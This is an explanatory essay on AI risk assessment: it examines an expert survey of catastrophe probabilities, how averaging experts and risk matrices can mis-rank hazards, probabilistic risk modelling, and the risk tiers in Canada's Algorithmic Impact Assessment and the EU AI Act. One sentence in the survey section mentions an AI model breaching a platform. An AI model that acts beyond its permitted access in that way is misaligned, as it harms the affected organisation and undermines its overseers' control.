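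The probabilities cannot simply be combined, either. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against this calculation because the risks are not independent, and the survey did not ask for an overall probability.

Restricting experts to their own fields makes each estimate better informed, but it also means that a different group rated each risk, which makes comparisons between risks less reliable. Suppose cautious experts give dangerous capabilities a 10% chance of catastrophe and false information 12%, while alarmed experts give them 30% and 32%. If three-quarters of the raters for dangerous capabilities are alarmed, but only a quarter of those for false information are, the averages are 25% and 17%. Dangerous capabilities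 would rank higher even though every expert considers false information the greater risk.

These numbers are invented, and there is no evidence that the real panels differed this much. But Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. Each expert rated about eight risks, so many must have rated both risks in any given pair. Comparing two risks using only the experts who rated both would show how much the choice of panel affects their order.

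### The 10% reference level

The study's most quoted result is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. That count is much less certain than it sounds. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a descriptive reference level and say that small changes to the rubric could move individual risks across it. Sampling error could do the same. False information, for example, is at 12.8%, but its interval starts at 8.9%.

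They also argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Neil Thompson, another of the researchers, makes the same point about nuclear power and aviation in MIT Sloan's announcement. This conclusion depends less on exact figures than the ranking does. The researchers describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". Dividing every probability by ten would leave the highest at about 2%, well below 10%, but a 2% chance of a million deaths in five years would still be far beyond what regulators accept from a power station. The comparison is weaker for catastrophes that cause only financial losses.

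The experts are not trained forecasters, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, though they defined catastrophe far more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths. The ratings will also become outdated quickly. They predate the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by an OpenAI model, which Axios mentions alongside the results.

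### Averaging the experts

Each published probability is the mean of the experts' probabilities, which can be far from what most of them think. If nine of ten experts put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and the other puts it at 90%, the mean is 10.8% and the median is 2%. Another common method, taking the geometric mean of the odds, gives 3.6%. A risk could therefore be among the 18 even if nine in ten experts put its probability below a quarter of the reference level.

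The mean is the right choice if each expert is equally likely to be correct, because a one-in-ten chance that the pessimist is right should raise the estimate. The median is safer if the extreme answers come from misreading the question, which the rubric made fairly easy to do. Publishing both would show which risks rank high because of a few very worried experts.

The Delphi rounds help correct misunderstandings, since an expert who sees an unexpected distribution of answers can reconsider, but they also make the answers less independent. In the final round, experts saw the previous results, other people's comments and an AI-generated summary of those comments. If this material shifted their answers in the same direction, the intervals in the table are too narrow, because they come from resampling the experts as if each had answered independently.

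### What Arrow's theorem implies

Combining experts' opinions brings to mind a famous result that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in the early 1950s. Suppose several people each rank at least three options, and a rule turns any possible set of their rankings into one consistent group ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet three conditions at once:

- If everyone ranks A above B, the group does too.
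- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Average ranks break the second condition. Suppose three experts rank three risks X, Y, Z, and two rank them Y, Z, X. Y has the best average rank, at 1.6, against 1.8 for X and 2.6 for Z. Without Z, X averages 1.4 and Y still averages 1.6, so X comes first. This is another rank reversal, caused by combining experts' rankings rather than criteria.

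The survey's question about top concerns has the same weakness. Disinformation campaigns and loss of consensus reality were separate options, so an expert worried about both had to use two of their three choices on them. If the researchers had merged the two options, that expert could have chosen another risk, and the order of the remaining risks might have changed.

The theorem applies only to rules that use nothing but the order of the options and must work for every possible set of rankings, so it does not imply that every way of combining expert opinions is arbitrary. If the experts' rankings are similar enough, majority voting can meet all three conditions. Averaging probabilities also avoids the problem, because it uses how much more likely an expert considers one risk than another. If every expert gives X a higher probability than Y, X also has the higher average. Removing Z changes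 neither average, and no single expert decides the order.

This escape works only if the numbers mean the same thing to everyone. Experts can in principle agree on what a 20% chance means, but they mean different things by a "catastrophic" loss if one adds up five years of scams while another imagines a single disaster, and no rule for averaging their answers can correct that afterwards.

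## Likelihood and severity matrices in AI risk standards

The experts in that survey gave a probability for every level of harm. Many organisations instead record only one word for a hazard's likelihood and one for its severity, then look up the pair in a table called a risk matrix. Its rows are levels of likelihood, its columns are levels of severity, and someone has decided in advance which cells are green, yellow or red. Governments and companies use such matrices in areas such as terrorism, road building and drinking water. A matrix avoids the main objection to the risk priority number because it does not require anyone to multiply ordinal ratings. Its problems come from dividing likelihood and severity, which are both continuous, into a few levels.

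### What the standards ask for

None of the main documents on AI risk requires a matrix. ISO/IEC 23894 and NIST's framework leave the choice of method open, while IEC 31010 and the EU's code for general-purpose AI explicitly permit a matrix.

ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), adapts ISO 31000 to AI. It has separate clauses on assessing consequences and likelihood, and lets any organisation customise the guidance to its context. NIST has published a table that matches these clauses to its own framework.

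The International Electrotechnical Commission and ISO jointly publish IEC 31010 (2019), which summarises techniques for assessing risks of every kind. The French engineering publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur criticises the standard for rating risk matrices as suitable for identifying, analysing and evaluating risks. However, the British standards body BSI points out that the standard makes no recommendation about how well a technique works in given circumstances, so the rating does not endorse matrices for any particular job. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) quotes a 2009 ISO standard that lists several weaknesses of matrices: raters differ a lot, the scales are hard to define unambiguously, and nobody can say how many low risks make a medium one.

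The EU document is the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and colleagues drafted. The code is voluntary, as Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. They may express the estimate as a score, matrix or probability distribution, or in another adequate format. The code's examples range from a single word, such as "moderate", to a matrix with percentages on one axis and euros on the other. A developer could therefore meet this requirement by rating a risk "unlikely" and "high impact".

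To decide whether to release a model, the developer normally defines tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describes the safeguards each tier would require. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what the model can do, and they may also include estimates of risk. The developer then adds a safety margin, for example because tests may not have brought out the model's full abilities, and releases the model only if the risks are acceptable.

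Capability tiers avoid combining likelihood and severity scores because they measure only what a model can do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that capabilities are sources of risk rather than risks. A test of how well a model writes malicious code does not show how many people would use it for an attack or how well their targets would be defended.

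### Cox's conditions on the colours

The standards permit matrices, and Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, studied mathematically what a matrix can do at best. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) goes through the argument step by step. In Cox's model, likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and the true size of a risk is their product, the expected loss. Cox sets three conditions.

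The first, weak consistency, is that every hazard in a red cell must have a larger expected loss than every hazard in a green one. Red and green cells therefore cannot share an edge. Points with the same expected loss form a downward-sloping curve, because a higher likelihood offsets a lower severity. If such a curve crossed a shared edge, part of the green cell would lie above it and part of the red cell below it, so some green hazards would be worse than some red ones. A red cell also cannot be in the bottom row or the left-hand column, where the expected loss can be close to zero. A matrix therefore needs at least three colours.

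The second condition, betweenness, is that a hazard whose likelihood and severity both rise gradually should not jump straight from green to red. No two-by-two matrix can meet this condition.

The third requirement, consistent colouring, is that hazards with equal expected losses should have the same colour. No grid can do this exactly, because cell edges are straight and lines of equal loss are curved. Cox therefore applies a looser version to the red and green cells and accepts errors in the yellow ones.

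Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets all three conditions.

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium likelihood | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low likelihood | Green | Green | Green |

A four-by-four matrix also has only one allowed colouring, with seven green cells, five yellow cells and a block of four red cells in the top right corner.

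Few people would want to use this colouring for AI. If the axes are cut into equal thirds, a hazard with a 30% chance of the worst outcome on the scale is green, with an expected loss of 0.30. A hazard at 0.35 on both axes is yellow, although its expected loss is only 0.12. Cox's conditions guarantee only that every red hazard has a higher expected loss than every green one. If hazards are spread evenly over the nine cells, about 12% of random pairs contain one red and one green hazard. According to Cox, typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of pairs.

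Many people colour their matrices by intuition. Most of the oil and gas papers discussed in a *Journal of Petroleum Technology* article broke Cox's conditions, for instance with red cells that were less risky than yellow ones. An AI company that coloured the whole "catastrophic" column red would also break them, but perhaps for a good reason. The conditions assume that the aim is to rank hazards by expected loss, and a company may want to be more cautious than that about disasters. If so, it should say so, because readers cannot tell from the colours whether the choice was deliberate or a mistake.

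### How a matrix can do worse than chance

The simplest matrix has two rows and two columns, with likelihood and severity each divided at 0.5. A hazard is rated high if both values are above 0.5, low if both are below, and medium otherwise. The hazards in this table are invented. For the last three, likelihood equals 0.75 minus severity, so the more severe hazards are less likely.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Class | Expected loss |
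|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Faulty medical advice | 0.51 | 0.51 | High | 0.26 |
| B. Failure of a payment system | 0.49 | 1.00 | Medium | 0.49 |
| C. Wrong refunds | 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.04 |
| D. Leaked records | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |
| E. Sabotaged water supply | 0.05 | 0.70 | Medium | 0.04 |

Hazard A ranks above hazard B although B's expected loss is nearly twice as large. B falls just below the likelihood threshold, and being far above the severity threshold does not raise its rank.

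C, D and E show the result that Cox calls "worse than useless". On their line, every low hazard has an expected loss of at least 0.125 and every medium hazard has less than that. Using the matrix to choose the worse of a low and a medium hazard would give the wrong answer every time, while a coin toss would be right half the time. This happens because likelihood and severity are negatively correlated. A hazard that is extreme on one axis is rated medium, but its low rating on the other axis makes its expected loss small.

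Real hazards don't lie exactly on such a line, so Vatanpour and colleagues tested the idea on data. They took 12 infections that people in Canada could catch from a blood transfusion and rated each one's severity from 10 to 100,000. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, but the matrix still classified the infections correctly, with every medium one posing a greater risk than every low one. A reversal appeared only after the researchers added hazards generated from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were classed as medium, with risk values of 0.21 and 0.5, while a virus in the low class had a value of 10 on the same curve.

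This suggests that complete reversals are less common than the theory might lead one to expect, although one small dataset with few serious risks is too little evidence to be sure. The matrix also had an advantage over Cox's, because each frequency level was ten times the one below. The other problem, which Cox calls range compression, was visible without generated data. Infections in the low class had risk values from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range.

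### Why rare, extreme AI harms are most exposed

The likelihood and severity of AI risks are probably negatively correlated, which causes problems for risk matrices. For example, chatbots make minor mistakes every day, while an AI-assisted pandemic would be very rare and very severe. Successful safety work strengthens this correlation, because people try hardest to prevent the worst harms. Vatanpour and colleagues expect the same correlation in most fields where organisations actively manage risks.

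Range compression is also greatest for these harms. A matrix usually has no lower limit on its rarest category and no upper limit on its most severe one, so risks of very different sizes can fall in the cell where the two meet. According to *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021), the lowest likelihood category in the UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of threats to the country, is anything below 0.2%. Suppose an AI matrix used that category and, like the expert survey, started its top severity level at about a million deaths. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths would share a cell with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion deaths, although the expected number of deaths is one in the first case and a million in the second.

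The organisation then treats both hazards according to the colour of that cell. If it is green, the second hazard may get no attention, and if it is red, money may go to the first instead of to reducing common harms that are much larger in total. Adding rows and columns for rarer and more severe events would help, but someone would have to judge whether a hazard's likelihood is one in a thousand or one in a million, and the single word "rare" was attractive because it avoided that judgement.

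### Matrices as aids to discussion

Defenders of matrices often put little weight on the colour a risk is given. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, writes that matrices keep a workshop focused and encourage discussion that is "sometimes more useful than the actual rating". Vatanpour and colleagues would keep matrices for similar reasons, provided that the results inform a decision but do not determine it.

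This could work for AI. If an engineer rates a cyberattack "unlikely" and a security officer rates it "likely", they have to explain their ratings, and may discover that one was thinking of this year and the other of the next five. Without the matrix, they might not have noticed the difference. But a regulator who receives only the completed matrix does not see that discussion. The EU code partly addresses this by asking developers to justify their estimates and explain their assumptions.

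Sutherland and colleagues tested how well people read matrices in two online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public, who answered questions about hypothetical flood risks. In the first experiment, people who saw a standard matrix answered an average of 7.60 out of 18 comparison questions correctly. People who read the same information in a short paragraph averaged 7.21, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

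The second experiment changed the labels. Each level of likelihood and impact was five times the level below, but standard labels number them 1 to 5, which makes the steps look equal. When the researchers relabelled the levels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, the average score rose from 7.61 to 10.39. People who saw the new labels in a paragraph also improved, so much of the benefit seems to come from the numbers rather than the grid. An AI company could easily make this change, but people using the new labels still got more than a third of the answers wrong.

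Colour may make decisions worse. Sutherland and Protopopescu report later studies in *Which risk should I fix?* in which people preferred actions that moved a risk from one colour to another, and highly numerate people showed this bias most. Suppose a company can afford to treat only one of hazards A and B from the table above. One control lowers A's likelihood from 0.51 to 0.49, which moves A from high to medium and reduces the expected loss by 0.01. The other halves B's likelihood, which leaves B at medium but reduces the expected loss by 0.245, about 24 times as much. A manager who wanted fewer risks in red cells would choose the first control.

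None of these experiments tests the main defence, because the participants in the 2021 study worked alone and had only one or two risks to consider. Researchers could test it by asking several teams of specialists to assess the same AI system, some with a matrix and some without, and comparing how many errors and hidden disagreements each team found.

### Modelled probabilities and losses

The usual proposal is to replace the matrix with direct estimates of probabilities and losses. Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as building scenarios that lead step by step from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how harmful each scenario is.

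Suppose, to use invented figures, that ten groups a year try to use a coding agent to attack a power company. On average, each group has a 20% chance of getting useful help from the agent and, with that help, a 5% chance of causing $100m of damage. This gives 10 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.1 successful attacks a year, or an expected annual loss of $10m. Unlike a cell in a matrix, the calculation shows where a control would act. A filter that halved the chance of useful help would halve the expected loss, and that one number could be revised after a new test.

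However, the steps may depend on one another. Suppose five of the groups are skilled, with a 40% chance of getting help and a 10% chance of then succeeding, while the other five have no chance at either step. The averages are still 20% and 5%, but the expected number of attacks is 5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.2, twice the earlier figure. Touzet and colleagues say that published work on quantifying AI risks tends to overlook such dependencies. A Bayesian network can represent them in a diagram that shows which events influence which, with probabilities attached.

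The inputs are also uncertain. If the number of attempts and the two probabilities could each be off by a factor of three in either direction, the true value of the $10m estimate could be anywhere from about $0.4m to $270m. A range that wide is uncomfortable to publish, but the same uncertainty exists when an assessor writes "unlikely" and "high impact".

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to compare two leading versions of this approach, one based on scenarios and the other on Bayesian networks. It found no consensus on what the state of the art is, which is a problem for the EU code because the code requires "state-of-the-art" risk modelling without defining it. Bayesian networks become hard to compute as they grow, and experts struggle to supply well-calibrated probabilities for them. The paper also lists how to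 validate the models as an open question. There is no record against which to check a model's estimates for a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Where the bands return

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method that engineers developed for spacecraft and nuclear power stations. Assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, its areas of knowledge, the actions available to it and the parts of society it could affect. They trace how each could lead to harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the damage. They then assign each risk a likelihood band and a severity band, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

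Wisakanto and colleagues think precise probabilities would be unjustified for events with little or no history, so they suggest coarse bands, such as one per order of magnitude. The result is still a pair of categories, as in a matrix, but the categories have numerical limits and assessors must record their evidence and assumptions.

When a matrix's bands have numerical limits, readers can judge how far to trust its ranking. The hypothetical risks below all fall in the band from 10,000 to 100,000 deaths.

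| Risk | Likelihood band | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0.1% to 1% | 10 to 1,000 |
| G | 1% to 10% | 100 to 10,000 |
| H | 10% to 100% | 1,000 to 100,000 |

G is one band above F, but F could still be up to ten times as large. H is two bands above F, so it cannot be smaller than F if the assessors have chosen the right bands. The same holds if both steps are in severity, or if one is in likelihood and one in severity. An organisation could therefore treat risks one step apart as tied and rank those two steps apart, which it could not safely do with only the labels "likely" and "unlikely". The two-step ranking is not guaranteed when a top or bottom band has no limit, so rare, extreme harms still need individual estimates.

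### When the failure modes are unknown

The harder objection to modelling is that the list of scenarios may be incomplete. Engineers can draw a power grid's generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each one fails, and combine the rates. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that this doesn't work for AI because nobody can divide a modern model into parts with known failure rates, developers keep changing it, and it may fail in ways its designers never considered. Jackson and colleagues make the same point about classical risk assessment, which assumes that people can identify most failure modes in advance.

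Leaving out a scenario can matter more than any error in the scenarios listed. Suppose a model's scenarios add up to a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the experts missed a pathway with a 5% yearly chance. The missing pathway adds 0.5 percentage points to the estimate, five times the modelled figure. Since the one-in-ten chance is itself a guess, a critic can fairly question whether the 0.1% estimate was useful.

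This is a reason to distrust the total, but not to prefer the matrix, which also contains only the hazards that somebody thought of. The two differ in how people may use them. People can easily compare a total of 0.1% with a legal limit, and a company just under the limit has an incentive to stop looking for new scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues advise leaving an ample buffer for unforeseen risks. They also search for hazards systematically instead of starting from the best-known ones, which should reduce omissions, though nobody can measure by how much. Jackson and colleagues call the resulting method "robust and defensible", but their judgement is not independent because Wisakanto is one of them.

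Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine estimated probabilities with fixed requirements for events that must not happen. A fixed requirement, such as keeping an AI agent physically disconnected from a power station's controls, gives some protection against failures that no one has listed. Such requirements are harder to set for what happens inside a model, because developers cannot yet prove how it will behave. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into verifiably safe AI systems. Until that research succeeds, AI risk management will have to rely more on estimates for the most severe risks than nuclear power stations do.

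## Risk tiers in Canadian and European AI rules

Some governments write risk tiers into their rules, so that a system's tier determines what its owner has to do. In Canada, federal officials answer a questionnaire about an automated system, and the total points put it in one of four levels. The European Union (EU) mostly uses lists of purposes for which a system is banned or considered "high-risk". Canada's rules cover systems that federal departments use to make or support decisions about their clients, while the EU's AI Act also applies to private companies.

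### How Canada's points work

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before a system goes into production. They must publish the results and meet the requirements for the system's level. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives the current scoring rules, dated May 2026. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points.

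| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13.0% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10.1% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8.9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4.7% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30.8% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 32.5% |

The impact questions cover rights, health, economic interests, the environment, how long a decision lasts, and whether it can be reversed. The data questions cover topics such as personal information and security classification. A score of 0% to 25% puts a system in level I ("little to no impact"), 26% to 50% in level II ("moderate"), 51% to 75% in level III ("high"), and 76% to 100% in level IV ("very high").

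These ranges leave small gaps. A system with 85 points scores 50.3% and one with 86 scores 50.9%, both between the top of level II and the bottom of level III. The official text has no rule for such scores. Rounding to the nearest whole number would put 85 points in level II and 86 in level III.

### The 80% rule for mitigation

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done about the risks, such as consulting people, checking data quality and setting up a way to appeal. The department deducts 15% from the raw risk score if the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum. A lower mitigation score has no effect.

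A system with 88 risk points scores 52%, which puts it in level III. Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so the system stays in level III with 61 mitigation points and gets the deduction with 62. The deduction lowers its score to 44% if the 15% is a share of the raw score, or to 37% if it means 15 percentage points. The official text does not specify which reading is correct, but both put the system in level II.

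The first 61 mitigation points therefore don't lower the score at all, while the 62nd lowers it by about 13 risk points. This can put two systems in the wrong order. A system with 98 risk points and 62 mitigation points drops to 49%, in level II. Another with 87 risk points and 61 mitigation points stays at 51%, in level III, although it has 11 fewer risk points and almost as many mitigation points.

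A department could also earn the deduction without consulting anyone, because consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points. With full marks on everything else, it would score 87%.

Rewarding safeguards is sensible, and the deduction can never lower a system by more than one level. But the Treasury Board could keep the incentive and remove the jump by making the deduction proportional to the mitigation score, up to 15%. The example system would then score about 46% with either 61 or 62 mitigation points.

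### Low ratings that offset a grave one

The Canadian score is a weighted sum, so it is compensatory. A system with the maximum for impact and no other points would score 52 of 169, or 31%, which is level II, "moderate impact". Adding the maximum for the decision and the algorithm would raise the score only to 44%, still level II. A system with no points for impact and the maximum in every other area would score 69% and count as "high impact".

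These are constructed extremes, and there is no evidence that a real assessment has looked like either. A system that can seriously harm people usually also handles personal data, so its scores in different areas tend to rise together. A milder version of the problem is more likely. An impact question is worth 2.6 points on average, about 1.5% of the total, so reporting that a wrong decision would be irreversible could barely change the score.

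The Treasury Board also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because an unknown safeguard adds no points. For risk questions, it means that a department that bought a system and cannot find out how it works may get a lower risk score than one that investigated and found a problem. Departments must repeat the assessment before the system goes into production, which helps if they have the answers by then.

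A minimum level for the most serious answers would deal with much of this. For example, the most serious answer about irreversible harm could put a system in at least level III, whatever its total score. NVIDIA's highest-of-three rule for models works in a similar way.

Assessing a second system cannot change the first one's level, because each system's score depends only on its own answers and a fixed maximum, but adding a question can, because it raises that maximum. The OECD's catalogue entry *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes an earlier version with 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. If the Treasury Board now added a risk question worth 8 points and the example system scored zero on it, the system's raw score would fall from 88 out of 169 (52%) to 88 out of 177 (just under 50%). It would drop to level II with no change to the system or its safeguards.

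### What changes with the level

Some duties apply at every level, including consulting lawyers, monitoring results and giving people a way to challenge decisions. Others depend on the score. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give 30 risk points and level I to a tool that helps manage a claims workload. At that level, the department did not have to get a peer review, notify the people affected or analyze how the tool affects different groups.

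According to a Government of Canada guide (2025), peer review is compulsory from level II, and levels II and III both require at least one expert, so moving the example system from level III to level II would not change that minimum. The two levels differ more in human involvement. As first issued in 2019, the directive let systems in levels I and II decide without direct human involvement but required a person to make the final decision in levels III and IV. The Treasury Board still lists human involvement among the requirements that increase with the level. If the dividing line is still between levels II and III, one mitigation point could determine whether a person or a machine makes the final decision on a claim.

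The level also depends on the department's own answers. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes that Canada's tool, like similar ones elsewhere, relies on self-assessment. Publishing the answers lets outsiders question them, although they may know too little about the system to do so.

### The EU's lists

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring, the untargeted collection of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, has applied since 2 December 2026.

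Many of the bans apply only if a system meets several conditions. The text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans manipulation only if the system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, materially distorts someone's behaviour, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A highly deceptive system that does little harm is not banned, because more deception cannot make up for less harm. In Canada's sum, by contrast, a high score on one factor can make up for a low score on another.

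Article 6 defines high-risk systems in two ways. One covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, if the product needs an independent safety assessment. The other covers the uses listed in Annex III, which has eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
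- justice and democratic processes

Only specific uses within each area count as high-risk, such as sorting job applications or setting a person's credit score. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explain how to apply Article 6. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from the compliance company Secure Privacy.

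Under the draft, a system's intended purpose determines whether it falls under Annex III, even if a person checks its output. An AI system that decides who qualifies for essential public benefits is therefore high-risk in the EU without any scoring, while in Canada a similar system could be in any of the four levels.

Lists can also omit uses of AI that a points system would cover. An AI system that decides who gets a commercial fishing licence could affect a family's whole income. Canada's questionnaire would cover it like any other federal decision, but it is hard to place on the EU's list.

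The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Standards bodies had published only one by then.

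### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm. It must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
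- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment

A system that profiles people, or uses personal data to evaluate them, is always high-risk. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, records its reasons and registers the system.

It is less clear whether the four conditions are the whole test. The European Commission calls them exhaustive and says there is no separate assessment of whether a system poses a significant risk. Gil Gasiola, in *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025), reads them as examples, which would let a provider argue for an exemption on other grounds. Under the Commission's reading, a harmless system that meets none of the conditions remains high-risk, while a system that meets one can be exempt even if it still poses some risk. The Commission limits such exemptions by interpreting the conditions narrowly and requiring that the system not materially influence the decision.

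The draft's examples show how fine the distinctions can be. A system that files visa documents into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" could be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. It would no longer be doing so if it also labelled documents "useful" or "less useful".

### Cut-offs and ties

Any system of classes has boundaries, and a list has them in the wording of its entries. These pairs also come from the Commission's draft:

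| Outside the high-risk class | High-risk |
|---|---|
| A chatbot that neutrally tells people when and where to vote | A chatbot that persuades people to vote for a candidate |
| A tool that drafts campaign slogans for a party to review | A tool that chooses which voters see a political advert |
| A credit assessment based on a company's accounts | A credit assessment of a person |
| A voter questionnaire with fixed scoring | An AI system that matches voters to parties |

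The distinction in the first pair seems reasonable, because persuasion can change how people vote and directions to a polling station usually don't. The distinction in the last pair is harder to defend, because both tools tell a voter which party is the closest match and could recommend the same party to the same person. But fixed scoring does not count as AI under the Act, so one tool is outside the law and the other has all the high-risk duties. Risk matrices have the same problem at the edges of their cells, where similar risks can get different ratings.

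A provider's description of a system can also change its risk class. The European Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its manuals and marketing present it as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. This makes it harder for providers to choose a class through wording alone, but the same software could still fall into different classes if two providers sell it for different purposes.

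The draft also prevents providers from gaining an exemption by splitting a system into parts. If several AI components together materially influence a decision about someone, the Commission treats them as one system, even if some would be exempt alone. This addresses splitting more directly than the firm with the divided risk register can, because the law can specify what counts as one item.

The Act does not rank systems within the high-risk class. A tool that marks exams and a lie detector for border guards are both high-risk, so the classification does not help an authority with few inspectors decide which to inspect first. The lack of an order at least avoids rank reversal. The Act uses no weights or totals, so adding another system to the market cannot move the exam tool above or below the lie detector.

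A provider may still score risks when it complies with Article 9, which requires it to estimate the risks of its system and ensure that the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, is acceptable. The Article contains no formula, so a provider could use a matrix or multiply ratings as NVIDIA does, with the problems those methods have.

### What the risk pyramid leaves out

The Commission presents the Act as a pyramid with four levels: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. Gil Gasiola argues that the pyramid distorts the law and proposes using a diagram of yes-or-no questions instead.

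One objection is that "limited risk" refers to the transparency duties in Article 50, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, rather than to a level of risk. Those duties apply to any system that does what the Article describes, including a high-risk one. A customer-service chatbot and a high-risk hiring chatbot can therefore share a duty that the pyramid shows only in the limited-risk class.

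The pyramid also omits systems exempt under Article 6(3). Providers of these systems must document and register them, so they have more duties than providers of minimal-risk systems and fewer than providers of high-risk ones. Gil Gasiola calls this missing level "non-high risk".

A more serious objection concerns systems exempted from a ban. Emotion recognition at work is legal for medical or safety reasons, but Gil Gasiola points out that the danger remains and that the law allows it only because the benefits may be greater. If such a system were not also on the high-risk lists, it could drop from the highest risk tier to the lowest. Gil Gasiola would automatically classify all such systems as high-risk. The gap makes little difference for emotion recognition because Annex III already lists it.

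Under the newest ban, a system can also fall from the top tier to the bottom because of its safeguards. An image generator that can easily produce sexual images of real people without their consent is illegal if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. With them it is legal, and if its provider sells it only for making pictures, it is probably not on the high-risk lists either, so it would have transparency duties but none of the high-risk ones. Cox's betweenness condition for matrices rules out such a jump from red to green. The jump is partly justified here because good safeguards remove much of the danger, but the system's tier depends on how a regulator interprets "adequate".

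Gil Gasiola's broadest criticism is that the Act has no procedure for moving a system from the minimal-risk class to a higher one, however strong the evidence of harm. A dieting chatbot that gives dangerous advice to people with eating disorders would therefore stay in the minimal-risk class unless it was a medical device or met the conditions of a ban. Other laws, such as consumer protection law, may still apply. Under Canada's questionnaire, a new kind of harm can at least raise a system's score, though possibly not by enough to change its level.

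### Eleven criteria without weights

The Commission can add uses to Annex III itself, but only in the eight existing areas, so it could not add the dieting chatbot. The new use must also pose a risk "equivalent to, or greater than" that of the systems already listed. Article 7(2) gives eleven criteria for judging this:

- the system's intended purpose
- how widely people use it
- the data it processes
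- how autonomous it is and whether a person can override it
- the harm or serious concern it has already caused
- how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect
- how much people depend on the result
- whether they are in a weak position compared with the system's user
- how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome
- the likely benefits
- the protection that existing law already provides

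The Act sets no weights for these criteria and no rule for combining them. Suppose the Commission were considering a tool that advises teachers on which pupils need extra tutoring, and the list did not already cover it. One official might want to add it because the pupils are young and cannot opt out. Another might object that teachers can overrule the tool and that tutoring does a lot of good. Even if they agreed on the facts, they could classify the tool differently because they weighted the criteria differently.

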